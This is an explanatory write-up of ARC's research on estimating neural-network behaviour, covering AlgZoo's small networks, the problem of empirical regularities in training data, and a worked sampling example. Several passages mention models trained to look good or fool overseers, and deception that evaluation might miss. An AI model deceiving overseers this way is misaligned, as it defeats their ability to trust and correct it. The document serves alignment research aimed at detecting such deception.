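Researchers have run intervention tests on much larger trained networks than they have analyzed with proofs or estimators. For example, Grant and colleagues trained alignment maps on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer language model. This is partly because researchers can swap activations at one location and leave the rest of the network unexplained, whereas an estimator has to cover the whole computation from input to output.

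ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard this is for trained networks. ARC spent the most time on networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
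| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC could check everything. In each of six regions, the difference between the network's two outputs is a linear function of the two input numbers. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers almost perfectly, with weights that agree to about one part in 2,000. It makes mistakes only in a thin wedge where the numbers are nearly equal, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, matching the measured rate. This approach doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer.

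ARC found some recognisable parts in the network with 432 parameters. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others hold the largest number with a different one excluded, and a network could use these values to compute which number is second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could explain only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons this way, and most of the others have too many strong connections to separate. ARC also hadn't accounted for the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complex.

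ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. The contrast with Gabriel Wu's result suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Wu's transformer has about 20 times as many parameters, but one attention head accounts for nearly all of its behavior, and the estimate only has to follow one simple mechanism.

### Facts that only data can supply

In all of these experiments on proofs and estimators, researchers could write down the distribution of inputs exactly. Nobody can do that for the text a language model reads. Intervention tests avoid the problem because they take their inputs from a dataset, but an estimator that works by deduction needs a mathematical description of the input distribution.

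David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written after he left ARC, calls this the place where the programme is most likely to fail. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but nothing inside the network explains why that name is common. The name's frequency is an *empirical regularity*, a fact about the training data that the network has learned and that an explanation has to take as given.

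But if we can take any fact as given, we could take it as given that a model behaves well whenever we ask it to. That would explain nothing, and it would hide the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts we can take as given. Requiring deeper explanations would cause problems too. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both, we might put effort into rediscovering Newton's theory, even though it played no part in the model's behaviour.

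An ARC researcher replied in the comments in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. ARC no longer takes any fact as given if it follows from computation alone. For example, ARC had once considered treating the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but it now expects to derive how much losing the queen hurts a chess program's chances. It counts only facts about an unknown data source as empirical.

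For those, ARC wants the simplest facts from which the network's behaviour follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up only a tiny part of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should favour explanations that derive it from simpler facts. This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on finding a measure of simplicity that works in practice, and ARC hasn't yet tested one.

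*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason for treating data and models differently. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, so samples of the model's behaviour could mislead us. Nothing has shaped the world's data in that way, so we can safely learn about it from samples.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the network computes x². To estimate its average output, we could run the network on T samples and average the results. Or we could use the samples to estimate the mean m, and then calculate the average output as m² + 1. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is 6/T for the first method and about 4/T for the second, so the second needs only about two-thirds as many samples for the same accuracy.

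The saving depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If they aren't, the second method can converge on the wrong answer however many samples we take. For text, the obvious substitute for a Gaussian is a generative model trained on real data, but then we have to explain that model too. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, another ARC researcher accepted that no realistic use of the method for AI alignment could avoid empirical regularities. ARC plans to focus first on networks whose inputs it can specify exactly, such as the 432-parameter network.
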